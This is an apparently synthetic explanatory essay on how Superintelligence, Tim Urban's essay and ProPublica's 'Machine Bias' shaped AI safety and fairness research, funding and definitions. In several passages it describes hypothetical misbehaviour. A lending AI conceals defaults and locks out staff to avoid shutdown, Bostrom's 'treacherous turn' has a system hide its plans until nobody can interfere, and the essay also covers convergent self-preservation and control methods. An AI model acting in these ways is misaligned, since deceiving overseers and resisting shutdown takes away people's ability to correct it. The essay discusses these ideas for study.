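# How popular books and journalism shaped the boundaries of AI alignment as a field

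## The two research communities and what would count as influence

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people intend or value. Writers disagree about how much the term covers. Some reserve it for the control of very capable systems, while others also apply it to unfair lending software. Two research communities work on problems the term might cover. The AI safety community deals mainly with systems that fail, escape human control or cause catastrophe. The AI ethics community deals mainly with fairness, accountability, transparency and the harm that systems already in use do to people. Since 2014, popular books, essays and news reports have also contributed to the dispute by describing to the public what the problem with AI is and, by implication, which researchers are working on it.

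The two communities now work largely apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one or the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a continuing struggle over scarce resources, including attention, public awareness and funding. Judging whether popular writing helped to produce or narrow that divide requires some idea of what the researchers were doing before the best-sellers appeared.

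### Three ways for one system to fail

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an early handbook chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014), covers all the relevant concerns, and its examples are still good. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a hypothetical bank that uses a learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications. The bank hides each applicant's race from the algorithm, but approvals for black applicants fall anyway. When testers submit ten apparently equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. An auditor might eventually find that the algorithm relies on addresses in poor districts. This is a failure of fairness, which concerns whether a system's errors and benefits fall justly on different groups.

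Bostrom and Yudkowsky's next example is a machine that scans airline luggage for weapons. Someone discovers a shape that, packed beside a pistol, stops the scanner from recognising the gun. The scanner lacks robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions differ from its training or when someone attacks it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky complained that this criterion seldom appeared in machine-learning journals.

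Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, with human extinction or permanent loss of control (existential risk) as the extreme case. The chapter uses the example of a toaster, which may catch fire if someone puts cloth in it, because the designer planned for bread. At worst, the fire burns down a kitchen. When an AI system acts across thousands of situations its engineers never pictured, nobody can specify the right behaviour for each one in advance, so the engineers would have to verify what the system is trying to do.

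The mortgage algorithm could fail in all three ways. It could be unfair, turning down sound applicants from poor districts. It could also lack robustness. Because it was trained while house prices were rising, it might keep approving loans when they fall, and brokers might work out which phrases raise an applicant's score. For the third failure, suppose a far more capable successor runs lending and reserves for most of the world's banks, with instructions to maximise reported repayments. It conceals defaults and locks out the staff who could shut it down, because both serve that target, and credit stops across whole economies. Fixing one of these faults need not fix the others. For example, a system that resists every attack could still discriminate against applicants from poor districts.

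Researchers disagree about which community robustness research belongs to. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counts it as a main branch of AI safety, but concedes that "AI safety" is a fuzzy catch-all. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted 69,290 conference papers by main focus. They reserved "safety" for work on highly capable systems and put work on the robustness of narrow or deployed models in a separate class, outside both safety and ethics. They rightly call these definitions their main design decision, since the apparent size of AI safety depends on how such robustness work is classified.

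### The communities in early 2014

In 2014, two institutes did almost all research on the safety of advanced AI and spent $1.75 million between them, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017). The count includes only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It excludes mainstream computer scientists whose work on verification or control might bear on the same problem. It therefore measures a community that recognised itself as one, and a popular book might plausibly enlarge that community.

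The older institute was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which dates from 2000 and where Yudkowsky worked. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013, when, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review: Friendly AI Research*, it turned to technical research on "Friendly AI", its name for advanced AI that would be safe and beneficial. A year later it had three full-time researchers. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review: Fundraising* (2014), the institute's funding for the year included $525,000 in cryptocurrency from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb; $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel; $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype; $690,000 from other individuals and corporate matching; and nothing from grantmakers.

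Bostrom founded the other, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford in 2005, with funding for three years. AI was not its main subject at first. In his insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that its first major project concerned the ethics of human enhancement and that it began with three salaried researchers besides the director. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing and eventually became *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote at a conference FHI hosted in September 2013, six years before he published his own popular book.

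Fairness research grew up in more ordinary surroundings. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, worked at Microsoft, IBM and the University of Toronto, and their paper, which appeared at a conference in 2012, gave the subject one of its first exact definitions: treat similar people similarly. Someone, perhaps a regulator, supplies a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y for the task at hand, running from 0 for people alike in every relevant respect to 1 for people wholly unlike. The classifier M gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, and it must satisfy

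D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. If two loan applicants stand 0.1 apart, then on the simplest choice of D their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. Within that limit the lender can pursue its own interests, and a standard method, linear programming, finds the best classifier the rule permits. The authors also showed that equal approval rates across groups can still leave individuals blatantly mistreated. The difficulty is the distance itself. Somebody has to decide who counts as similar to whom, and they admitted that justifying such a measure was among the hardest parts of their scheme.

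Moritz Hardt, one of those authors, later organised a one-day workshop with Solon Barocas in Montreal on 12 December 2014, alongside the main annual machine-learning conference. Their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presented the workshop (FAT/ML for short) as a response to growing anxiety about automated decisions in employment, policing and health care. The organisers drew on a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year, which they cite in the workshop's description. The review's authors feared that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it.

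*Superintelligence* had been out for a few months by then, but nothing in the announcement refers to it, and the best-known journalism on unfair algorithms did not appear until more than a year later. Popular accounts after 2014 did not create either community or the idea of treating the concerns together. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already discussed the mortgage algorithm and the superintelligent machine together as matters of ethics, in a chapter that circulated well before its publication date. Pendleton (2011) recommended it in a blog post, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

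### Boundary-work

Philosophers long looked for the trait that separates science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn instead asked how scientists distinguish science from other activities in practice, when they stand to gain from the distinction. He used the term "boundary-work" for their habit of picking out certain characteristics of science to set it apart from a rival activity.

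Gieryn's best example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured and wrote for the public. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy, but as abstract and pure when he argued against engineers, whose steam engines seemed to owe little to theory. Gieryn did not call this bad faith, because science is all of those things and Tyndall chose the description that served each dispute. Such disputes had material consequences. When Edinburgh's anatomists succeeded in defining phrenology, the reading of character from the skull, as outside science, its champion George Combe lost his bid for a university chair and his followers lost the use of lecture halls. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting the phrenologists as scientists.

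According to Gieryn, a profession does boundary-work when it wants to expand into territory that others claim, monopolise its own by casting rivals as amateurs or frauds, or protect its autonomy by placing blame elsewhere. He expected specialties within science to argue in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find such arguments between AI safety and AI ethics, over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics and whose questions deserve funding.

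Gieryn's concept of boundary-work does not fit popular accounts exactly, because he mostly studied people arguing for their own profession, and journalists have no research of their own to defend. But a journalist's story can still shift a field's boundaries once researchers start quoting it to funders or in arguments with each other.

An author writing about AI for general readers can merge the concerns described above, separate them or rank them. Merging them means presenting biased mortgage decisions and runaway machines as a single problem. This is close to Gieryn's expansion, since whoever speaks for the merged problem gains authority over both concerns. Separating them means treating them as distinct problems for distinct experts. The distraction argument, which holds that focusing on catastrophic risk takes attention, money or political will away from present harms such as discrimination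 and surveillance, is a ranking, and so is the reply that extinction outweighs everything else. Many books do more than one of these, sometimes within a chapter.

### Traces and tests

If a popular account changed what researchers did, there should be evidence beyond its sales figures. Citations are the easiest evidence to find but the weakest, because a researcher can cite a best-seller in an opening sentence and then carry out the study she had already planned. Grants are better evidence because they have dates and amounts, and funders often write down their reasons. Jobs show whether anyone built a career on the idea, and recruits can say what brought them in. Joint letters, conferences and campaigns, along with the quarrels that end these alliances, come closest to showing where people think the field's boundary lies.

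A trace alone is weak evidence of influence. Assessing each one requires checking whether the account came first, whether the people who acted name it as a reason, and whether the change would probably have happened anyway.

"Fairness Through Awareness", by Dwork and colleagues, is a useful test case because it opens with a piece of journalism. In August 2010 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a credit card company was using data from a tracking network to decide which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The report appeared about eight months before the first version of the paper, which cites it as a motivating example, so it meets the timing criterion and, more or less, the testimony criterion. The counterfactual case for influence is weaker. The paper's definition of fairness generalises differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for databases that Dwork had helped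 to develop by 2006, and the core idea could well have come from there without the report. The report probably supplied the paper's worked example, an advertising network, but not the mathematics.

Timing can mislead in other ways. FHI made its technical hires of 2011 and 2012 before *Superintelligence* was published, but according to Sandberg an early manuscript was circulating at a conference in January 2011. Researchers also look for stories. Cathy O'Neil (2014), in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Big Data Models*, a report on the Montreal workshop for her blog mathbabe, describes participants agreeing that they needed their own cherry-picked examples to counter the ones they saw in Congress, since "people respond to stories, especially to stories with innocent victims". O'Neil was then writing a popular book on the subject. When researchers later seized on a story of that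 kind, it partly met a need they had already expressed.

Testimony has its own weaknesses. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's blog posts and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. That is good evidence that writing outside academic journals brought money to AI safety before *Superintelligence* was published, but it only shows how donors first found MIRI. When asked why they gave, nearly all cited the importance of the mission, and about half cited the new technical research. Testimony is also limited by what people remember and what they knew at the time. O'Neil recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study unfair models, nobody else, as far as she knew, was looking at the subject, but Dwork and colleagues released their paper that same year.

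The counterfactual is the hardest to settle, because a best-seller and a new field can share a cause. In the early 2010s, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, began to improve rapidly at tasks such as recognising images and speech. Companies used more AI, which gave fairness researchers more to study. The same gains made very capable AI easier to take seriously and gave publishers a reason to want books about it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal emergence of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, as organisations adopted AI in practice. AI Impacts, the research project that republished Farquhar's count, put investment deals with AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, after growth of around 50% a year. That growth rate implies over $2 billion in 2014, more than a thousand times what MIRI and FHI spent together. During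 such a boom, a book about AI could sell well and research on its subject could grow even if no researcher had read it.

The way around this is to look for effects too specific for the boom to explain, such as a field that grows faster than machine learning as a whole, papers that study the case a reporter uncovered, or a donor with no earlier interest who names the book. Simple before-and-after comparisons are unreliable at this scale. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports donations of $1,237,557 for the year in which *Superintelligence* appeared, slightly less than in 2013, but a single gift of about $525,000 in 2013 accounts for the whole shortfall.

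## Superintelligence and the first large grants for AI safety, 2014 to 2015

MIRI's donations did not rise in the year *Superintelligence* came out. The large sums came in 2015, through a newer organisation, and some of the people handling the money said at the time that the book had helped attract it.

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014. Bostrom (2014) says he wrote the book for an earlier version of himself, an audience he feared "could prove a narrow demographic", and warns that many of his points are probably wrong. It still reached 17th place on *The New York Times*'s list of best-selling science books that August.

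### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom thinks it somewhat likely that machines will overtake people in general intelligence this century, though he does not argue that a breakthrough is near. Most of the book is about what would happen after machines overtook people.

He starts with speed. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine that was good enough at it could improve its own design, and the improved machine would be better placed to make the next improvement. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as a ratio:

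dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence. O is "optimization power", the effort and skill going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", how strongly the problem resists that effort. At first the effort comes from human engineers. Past a crossover point the system does most of the improving itself, so O grows with I. If R stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. With a first doubling in six months, five years would bring ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain. But if R rises in proportion to I, the growth in O and R cancels out, and the system gains the same fixed amount each year. A machine that started improving at the same rate would then be only about eight times as capable after five years. The outcome therefore depends heavily on R, which nobody knows how to measure.

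*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a journal review, collected objections that concern different parts of this ratio. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that R rises steeply because some problems grow exponentially harder, so machines might hit the same limits as brains. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found surprisingly little evidence that more effort reliably speeds up a technology's progress. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, because "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate tasks, with no single place to improve it. Hanson's objection is the most damaging to Bostrom's main scenario, in which one project gains such a lead that it can impose its goals on everyone. Brundage admired the book but thought it hardly settled the matter.

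Bostrom then asks what such a machine would want. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage gives the example of an agent as clever as Einstein that wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The thesis rules out the idea that a clever enough machine is bound to work out the right thing to do and then do it, but because it is a claim about what is possible, it leaves open how likely a bad goal is.

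The instrumental convergence thesis does more to make the danger seem probable. Whatever a system's final goal, certain sub-goals will usually help: staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, getting smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The bank machine described earlier locked out its staff because it could not collect repayments if someone switched it off.

Testing may not expose the problem. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do that only by giving helpful answers and making money. Once it is strong enough, it can satisfy the goal more fully by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. A system that foresaw objections would hide the plan until nobody could interfere. Bostrom calls this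 change of behaviour a "treacherous turn", and it means that years of good conduct are weak evidence of safety.

This leads to what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence would do. He thinks people will get only one chance to solve it, because a hostile superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it. He sorts the methods into two types. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by sealing it off from the world or fitting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes its goals, whether by writing rules directly, giving it modest goals, or having it work out what people would want on reflection. Bostrom regards capability control as a stopgap, and Brundage noted that no method of motivation selection was close to being usable.

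### What Bostrom left out

None of the book's fifteen chapters has a section or box on discrimination, although Bostrom knew that algorithms could discriminate. He had co-written the handbook chapter about the mortgage algorithm that turned down black applicants.

Bostrom uses existing systems both as an early sign of later problems and as a source of false reassurance. For the first, he gives a box to the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped cause a brief plunge in American share prices. In a passage quoted in *Book Review* (2026), he concludes that safety functions need to run automatically instead of relying on human supervision, and says the theme will return with superintelligence. The false reassurance comes in the story that leads up to the treacherous turn, in which a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Engineers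 build smarter systems, accidents fall, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Bostrom accepts this conclusion for weak systems but argues that it fails for strong ones.

A biased lending algorithm would not have fit Bostrom's story, because improving it need not make it fairer. A better algorithm may find better proxies for race. Bostrom chose crashes and misfires as his examples, which made present harms look like early problems that ordinary engineering would fix, though he may not have noticed this.

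He also ranked the problems, at least by implication. The preface describes superintelligence as quite possibly the most important challenge humanity has ever faced, and probably the last. This is not an argument against working on fairness. Brundage came closest to identifying what this ranking left out when he remarked that AI already affected billions of people every day, so governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

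Many readers met Bostrom's argument in a livelier form through Tim Urban's two-part essay *The AI Revolution*, published on his blog Wait But Why in January 2015. Urban recommended Bostrom's book as the most thorough treatment of the dangers, but replaced its hedged prose with stick figures and a story about Turry, a machine that a small start-up builds to write friendly notes in convincing handwriting. Turry gets an hour's access to the internet. Some weeks later everyone on Earth dies, and Turry goes on to fill space with note-writing machines. The essay includes orthogonality, convergence and the treacherous turn. It also has the same omission as the book, in a plainer form. Urban told readers that the narrow AI of the day was not especially scary, and that the worst it could do was cause an isolated disaster such as a power cut or another Flash Crash.

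The essay came out about a week after Elon Musk promised the money described below, so it cannot have prompted the gift. If it influenced anyone, it was readers who later began working on AI safety, and the place to look for that influence is in surveys of recruits to the field.

### From a recommendation to 37 grants

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had publicly expressed worry about AI before the book came out. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in an AI company partly to keep an eye on a technology with potentially dangerous outcomes. In early August he made headlines with a Twitter post that recommended *Superintelligence* and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

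The money went through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer organisation near Boston. Its founders included Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was also its president, and Jaan Tallinn, already a donor to MIRI. In January 2015 FLI gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico for a conference on the future of AI, and then published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of the AI company DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Musk pledged $10 million within days. A week later, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) listed eight outlets that had covered the pledge.

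FLI invited short proposals by 1 March. By the end of that month it had received about 300, requesting around $100 million in total, and had asked roughly the strongest quarter of applicants for full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). It had planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift in this round. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, judged that this would leave good proposals unfunded and added $1,186,000. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser, helped review the first-round applications for Open Philanthropy, and in 2016 he co-wrote a list of five safety problems.

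On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards worth about $7 million, though its later record, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. Either figure is about four times what MIRI and FHI together spent in 2014, but the grants ran for up to three years. The largest, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. At the other end of the range, $49,310 paid for another year of part-time research at AI Impacts (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

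### What the money was for

The priorities document behind the open letter is a better guide to the new field's boundaries than the book. Its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divides the work into short-term and long-term research and organises the technical research in both under the same four headings. Verification means checking that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets them doesn't behave in unwanted ways. Security covers protection against deliberate attack, and control covers whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

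Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to collect as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly empties its container and cleans up the same dirt. The unfair mortgage algorithm fails in much the same way, because it meets its specification but does something its owners should not want. Fairness could therefore easily have been included under validity.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Russell and colleagues, lists legal and ethical questions about self-driving cars, moral trade-offs by machines, autonomous weapons, privacy and professional ethics, but not discrimination by algorithms. It mentions race, class and gender once, in a passage on employment, where it notes that automation may widen inequality along those lines. It cites *Superintelligence* six times, always in the half on long-term research. *AI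 Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda for work on existential risk, still described many of its own research directions as approaches to the 2015 priorities.

The awards followed a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes every project, and sorting the projects by main subject gives roughly the following.

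| Main subject | Projects | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level or superhuman AI | 11 | Ramana Kumar: toy agents that reason about whether to modify themselves |
| Robustness, verification and security | 8 | Thomas Dietterich: systems that notice situations their designers never foresaw |
| Teaching machines human preferences or ethics | 8 | Stuart Russell: inferring what people want from what they do |
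| Law, economics, weapons and professional conduct | 8 | Heather Roff: what "meaningful human control" of weapons requires |
| Explanation, and a summer school | 2 | Manuela Veloso: robots that explain their choices |
| Fairness between groups | 0 | None |

Some of these classifications are arguable. Michael Wellman's study of how trading algorithms might destabilise markets is counted here under economics but could equally go under robustness. None of the projects, however, could be reclassified as fairness research. Vincent Conitzer's team hoped that a machine able to make moral judgements might help people notice their own biases, which is different from making an algorithm fair. Benjamin Rubinstein's summary mentions credit risk, but only as one of several settings in which people try to game an algorithm. The programme funded work on two of the three faults in the mortgage example.

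It is harder to say who drew that line, because FLI published only the winning proposals and outsiders can't tell whether fairness researchers applied and were rejected or never applied. The call for proposals gave priority to work that would keep AI beneficial even if its abilities came to greatly exceed current ones. In early 2015, when FAT/ML had held only one workshop, someone studying biased hiring software might reasonably have read that call and looked for funding elsewhere.

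Robustness research, on the other hand, did move into AI safety. Dietterich was president of the main American association of AI researchers, Veloso was one of its past presidents, and Francesca Rossi, another winner, headed the field's main international conference body. None of them needed Bostrom's argument to justify studying unreliable systems. Open Philanthropy described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into AI safety. It also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. For those projects, the grant may have changed how the research was labeled more than the research itself, but the label still affects what counts as AI safety.

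Public accounts of the programme were broader and less alarming than the book. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, Vanian (2015) told *Fortune* readers that the feared disasters were practical ones, not the Hollywood kind, and asked who should get the ticket if a robot runs a red light. Tegmark announced the grants in the week a new *Terminator* film opened, and complained that the film's scenario distracts people from the real issues posed by future AI. Critics soon made the same complaint about him and his colleagues.

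### How much the book had to do with it

Two sources link the book to the funding. A note that introduced the call for proposals to effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and effort) described Musk's gift as "motivated in part by" *Superintelligence*. Its writer was helping with the competition and was in a position to know. Then, in July, Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that the grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI, and that this growth "follows" its director's best-selling book, which Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed. "Follows" may only mean "came after", and the announcement came from the author's own university, which had good reason to credit him.

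FLI gave a different account. According to its announcement, Musk donated because he saw so many leading researchers sign the open letter, and it quotes him as saying that he agreed with them. Both accounts could be true, since Musk could have become worried because of a book and then donated because respected people told him the worry was sound. But in FLI's account the letter prompted the donation, and FLI might have organised a letter from AI researchers without any best-seller.

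In the acknowledgements of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks Musk, Tallinn, Tegmark, Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, among others, for discussions that clarified his thinking. So Musk had already talked over the ideas with Bostrom before he recommended the book. The grants still seem more like a small circle suddenly reaching well beyond itself than one paying its friends, since 29 of the 36 people besides Bostrom who led winning projects are not on that list. But the other seven are, and Bostrom's centre received $1.5 million.

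Open Philanthropy provides the weakest evidence of the book's influence. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had published a long critique of MIRI in 2012 and declined to recommend it to donors. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy named risks from AI as a priority. Its explanation of the grant rests on the plausibility of human-level systems arriving this century and the rare chance to help a young field, and never mentions *Superintelligence*. Its staff hardly needed the published book to learn its arguments. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision, had worked at FHI, and that MIRI's former director Luke Muehlhauser had joined GiveWell as an analyst. Bostrom thanks both in the book, Muehlhauser for especially detailed comments. According to Open Philanthropy, Daniel Dewey, the FHI researcher who had helped FLI run the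 competition, was its programme officer for AI risk by 2017.

The arguments also predated the book. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, Steve Omohundro wrote about convergent sub-goals in 2007, and Bostrom set out both of his theses in a journal article in 2012. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile from November 2015, treats the book as only the most visible of his responses to ideas he had met two decades earlier. Goertzel (2015), an AI developer, allows in his critique *Superintelligence* that Bostrom's book may have prompted Musk and Gates to speak up, but he found its themes familiar from Bostrom's papers. Russell and Tegmark had warned about advanced AI in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, with Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, and they already listed FLI among the few institutes working on it. The priorities document also presents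 itself as a continuation of earlier work, by a panel that the American AI association convened in 2008 and whose members were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

Deep learning was meanwhile making the subject respectable. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, half a year before Bostrom's book came out, the press reported that the founders had secured a promise of an ethics board. The deep learning boom explains why more money went into AI, but not why a grant competition favoured research on machines far more capable than those of the time. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and suspected that small budgets and a hurried process had put off some of the leading laboratories.

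The main remaining alternative explanation for the gift is the circle of people the book came from, and the evidence cannot fully separate the two influences. By 2013 the circle had the arguments, the institutes and at least one rich donor, but it had stayed small. It lacked a statement of the case that an outsider could recommend in a sentence. *Superintelligence* provided one, and Musk recommended it. The book probably made his gift more likely or led him to make it earlier. It seems to have had less influence on the form of the gift, since FLI wrote a broader programme than Bostrom's and much of it went to mainstream computer scientists.

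### The founding of OpenAI

Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched OpenAI with several researchers in December 2015. Both had already endorsed *Superintelligence*. In a blog post that February, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended the book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. The timing is consistent with the book having influenced OpenAI's founding, but Altman's post explained his fears, not a plan for a laboratory.

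The plan had a more immediate source in an email Altman sent Musk in May 2015, which came out years later in their lawsuit. Altman wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that in that case it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In chapter 14 of his book, Bostrom discusses the perils of racing and the benefits of collaboration. He also wanted superintelligence developed only for the common good. OpenAI's founders took up that last idea in their launch statement, where they promised to benefit humanity as a whole but did not mention the book. The decision to start a rival to the leading laboratory is hard to derive from what Bostrom wrote about racing and collaboration. Altman seems to have taken from Bostrom a reason to think the technology mattered enormously, and to have drawn his own conclusion about who should build it.

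## ProPublica's "Machine Bias" and the growth of fairness research, 2016 to 2018

None of the 37 projects that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015 dealt with fairness between groups. Researchers who studied it had a small workshop and, by their own account, too few stories that would move politicians. In May 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom in New York, published such a story along with the data behind it.

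### Risk scores in Broward County

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and two colleagues, opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had joined a friend in grabbing a child's bicycle and a scooter worth a total of $80. Vernon Prater, who was white and had served five years for armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. A program called COMPAS rated their risk of committing another crime, giving Borden 8 out of 10 and Prater 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

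Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, computed the scores from 137 questions about a defendant's record and life, none of them about race. But Tim Brennan, a Northpointe founder, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate. Some judges took the scores seriously. In Wisconsin, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer had agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, said they were about as bad as they could be, and imposed two years in state prison.

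In 2014, Eric Holder, then US attorney general, asked the federal sentencing commission to study whether such scores were biased. The commission did not, so ProPublica's reporters ran their own study. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. They obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the Broward County sheriff, and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They matched names and birth dates to the county's criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They then compared these outcomes with the scores, counting anyone with a medium or high score (5 or more) as flagged because Northpointe had advised agencies in its guide that those scores deserved more attention than low ones.

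| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffenders whom COMPAS missed | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its story on the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. In a separate analysis that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

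Northpointe based its defence on the last row. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Roughly six in ten flagged people of either race reoffended, and Northpointe held that a test which is right equally often for both groups can't be biased. The 37-page critique also objected that the reporters had ignored the difference in reoffending rates and had grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the regression had adjusted for reoffending, and that counting only the high scores made the disparity worse, with Black non-reoffenders three times as likely as white ones to be flagged.

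Both sides had read the same table correctly. Defendants flagged by COMPAS were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, which is what a judge wants to know. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the chance of being flagged differed by race, and this matters to a defendant who isn't going to reoffend. An expert quoted in ProPublica's general reply made much the same point, saying that the score might be unbiased to the sentencer and biased to the defendant.

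### How the quarrel became mathematics

Could a better score satisfy both sides? Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the simplest proof that it usually can't. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an identity that holds for any score that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

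Here p is the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score does not flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it does flag.

A score can have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people and still have different false positive rates. If 500 people in the first group reoffend, the score correctly flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. If 400 people in the second group reoffend, the score correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who do not, a rate of 26.7%. The score works equally well in both groups by two reasonable measures, but people who do not reoffend are 1.5 times as likely to be flagged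 if they are in the first group. When reoffending rates differ, the false positive rates can be equal only if the PPVs or FNRs differ or the score predicts perfectly.

The identity explains why COMPAS had a gap in false positive rates, but it doesn't determine the gap's size. Using ProPublica's figures, it shows that if COMPAS had missed white reoffenders as rarely as Black ones, with no loss of precision, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23.5%. The actual rate was lower because a single cut-off, applied to a group with lower scores overall, also misses more of that group's reoffenders.

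Chouldechova showed how the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported can lead to unequal sentences when judges punish flagged people more heavily. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the extra penalty were twelve months, the COMPAS figures imply that Black non-reoffenders would serve about two and a half months more than white ones on average, even though the score satisfies the standard test of fairness from educational and psychological testing. The gap in false positive rates also persisted among people charged only with misdemeanours, including those with short records.

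ProPublica reported in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* (December 2016) that she later tried the opposite compromise, changing how the scores were read so that they were wrong equally often about both races. The share of flagged people who reoffended stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so a flag no longer indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

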